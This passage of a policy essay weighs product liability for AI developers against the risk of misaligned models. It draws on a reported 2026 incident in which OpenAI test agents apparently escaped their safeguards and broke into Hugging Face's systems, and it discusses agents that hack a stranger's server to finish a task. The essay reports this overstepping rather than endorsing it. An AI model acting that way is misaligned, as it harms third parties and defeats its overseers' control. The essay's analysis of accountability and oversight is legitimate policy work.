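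David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, supports product liability for a different reason. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* places him among people in the technology world who regard talk of extinction as nonsense or as a ruse by companies trying to lock in their dominance. When Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the labs to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability".

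At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose position Großmann quotes, believes that AI could cause human extinction and wants all development to stop until someone solves alignment. People can therefore support developer liability without worrying about misalignment, and those who do worry may not think liability is the answer. This doesn't refute the argument from defects, but it suggests that the argument is not what persuades most people.

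### Whether liability leaves the remedy with the company

The critics' complaint about misalignment also applies to liability. A court can order a company to pay damages, but it does not redesign the model, so the company decides how to avoid paying again. After the German ruling, for example, Google could improve its summaries, show fewer of them or drop the feature. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of the summaries, which at five trillion searches a year would mean roughly 16,000 wrong summaries a second.

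Weil counts this freedom in favour of liability, since the company knows more about its models than any official does. In a discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a participant worries that some descriptions of AI risk present more careful developers as the solution and hide the structural pressures to be less careful. That objection applies less to liability than to voluntary safety work, because liability changes one of those pressures.

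Hobbhahn's remark raises a more serious difficulty. If the prospect of billions of dollars in sales has not led developers to build models that stay within their instructions, the threat of damages may not either. The two incentives differ, because customers reward a developer for agents that serve them well and may not care much if an agent breaks into a stranger's server to finish the job. Damages would give the developer a reason to prevent the stranger's losses too. But developers may be unable to fix some flaws for now, however much they spend.

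Liability can still change whether the company runs or releases such a model. In the earlier example of a $300 million model that might cause a $10 billion disaster, a developer with no way to make the model safer would release it under negligence but not under strict liability. The critics say that talk of misalignment hides this decision. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm that results if it releases the model.

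But the company would still be judging its own risks, and the events of summer 2026 give little reason to trust that judgment. OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in and carried on after each. Nguyen and colleagues also say the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

Courts can uncover evidence that a company would not volunteer. According to Nguyen and colleagues, nearly everything the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI's report, a report by METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face's blog post and a conference briefing by OpenAI's researchers. The METR report did not cover the facts that a plaintiff would most want: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

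Fifteen states have joined in demanding more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Gravestein reports that fifteen attorneys general told the company to preserve all material related to the break-in. California's subpoenas have so far produced little, so the power to demand evidence depends on courts being willing to enforce it. Yao and the Future of Life Institute would both let courts hold missing records against the developer, which would give developers a reason to keep them.

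Developer liability mostly depends on somebody suing. On July 31, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that his company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A company that works with AI developers daily may have good reasons not to sue one. California and a public interest nonprofit have since each brought a case. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

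An insurer could act before anyone was injured or sued. If OpenAI had needed outside insurance for its tests, and the policy had required prompt reports of every escape, the insurer could have asked about the message board in May. It could also have refused to cover the restart on July 7, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face.
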